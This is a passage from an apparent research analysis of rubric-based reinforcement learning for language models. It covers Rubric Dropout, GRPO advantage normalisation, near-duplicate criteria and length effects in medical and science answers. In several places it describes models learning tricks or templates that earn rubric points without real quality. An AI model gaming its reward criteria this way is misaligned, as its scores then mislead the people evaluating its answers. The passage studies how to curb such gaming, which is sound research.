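Suppose a correct dosage earns five points. Removing half the criteria at random lowers this to 2.5 on average, but it also halves the average value of every other criterion, so the relative importance of the criteria stays the same. If nobody writes the dosage criterion, a correct dosage earns nothing at any step. Random removal cannot supply a criterion that the full rubric lacks, so any benefit from it must come from something else.

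Yang and colleagues suggest that the benefit comes from noise. The variance that dropout adds to an answer's point advantage is

f(1 − f) · (w₁²δ₁² + w₂²δ₂² + … + wₖ²δₖ²)

where δ₁ is the answer's verdict on the first criterion minus the group average. The noise is greatest when an answer's advantage rests on one heavy criterion, so it should slow the learning of tricks that satisfy a single criterion. They call this a motivating intuition, not an established mechanism.

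The results fit this explanation only loosely. The factor f(1 − f) is 0.24 at both 40% and 60%, but the medical score rose by 0.4 in one case and fell by 0.5 in the other. Yang and colleagues attribute the fall to having too few criteria left. A more serious problem is that noise should slow the learning of specific content more than the learning of templates, yet specific content gained the most in the experiments. Because each prompt has its own random selection of criteria, a template that satisfies "well-organized" still earns points on about half the prompts in every batch, and much of the noise averages out. The noise does not average out in this way for a criterion that appears in only one prompt.

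Another possible explanation is GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which the variance formula leaves out. In a group of two answers where one is better on k criteria and worse on none, the better answer's advantage on the full rubric is +1 whether k is one or five. If each criterion has a 50% chance of removal, the answers tie whenever all k are removed, so the average advantage is 1 − 0.5ᵏ, or 0.5 for one criterion and 0.97 for five. Dropout therefore halves the incentive to improve on a single criterion but barely reduces the incentive to improve on many, and this effect does not average out over a batch. The calculation covers only the simplest case, and the experiments don't isolate the effect.

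Under either explanation, it would make sense to remove near-duplicate criteria together, since otherwise a model can keep earning points from the duplicate with the same trick. Yang and colleagues report that doing this raised the largest model's score by 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science. They also report a 2.8-point gain for the 4-billion-parameter medical model, but that compares the later of two runs for each method. In the earlier runs, removing near-duplicates together scored 1.1 points lower.

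### Length, aggregation and content

*Rubric Dropout* improves policies without adding any criterion, so an improvement after adding criteria does not prove that any were missing. FORK's results are harder to interpret because it at once penalizes false and unnecessary sentences, combines the scores differently, and cuts the average answer from 9,195 characters to 3,533.

Ryu and colleagues did not test necessity and correctness separately. A shorter answer contains fewer false statements even if the model is no more accurate per sentence, so the recovery in factual correctness could come entirely from brevity. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a tighter length limit made answers 42% shorter but hardly improved appropriateness. Brevity alone may therefore not explain the recovery, although that study measured appropriateness rather than factual correctness.

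Comparisons that change fewer things at once give better evidence that the content of the criteria matters. FORK's precision stayed high with a plain average, so its gain doesn't depend on the F-score. With the same weighted sum, criteria drawn from great answers worked better than criteria drawn from good ones. But neither comparison adds back one criterion known to be missing and checks whether the resulting fault goes away.

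For a cleaner test, researchers could start with a rubric that penalizes false dosages and train three groups of policies, each with several random seeds. The first group would use the full rubric, the second would use it without the dosage criterion, and the third would use it with the dosage criterion replaced by an unrelated one of equal weight. A pharmacist would count false dosages per answer and per dosage given. If false dosages were equally common in all three groups, omitting the criterion would not be the cause. If they were more common in both the second and third groups than in the first, the omission would be the cause. A change in the number of criteria could not explain the result, because the first and third groups would have the same number.
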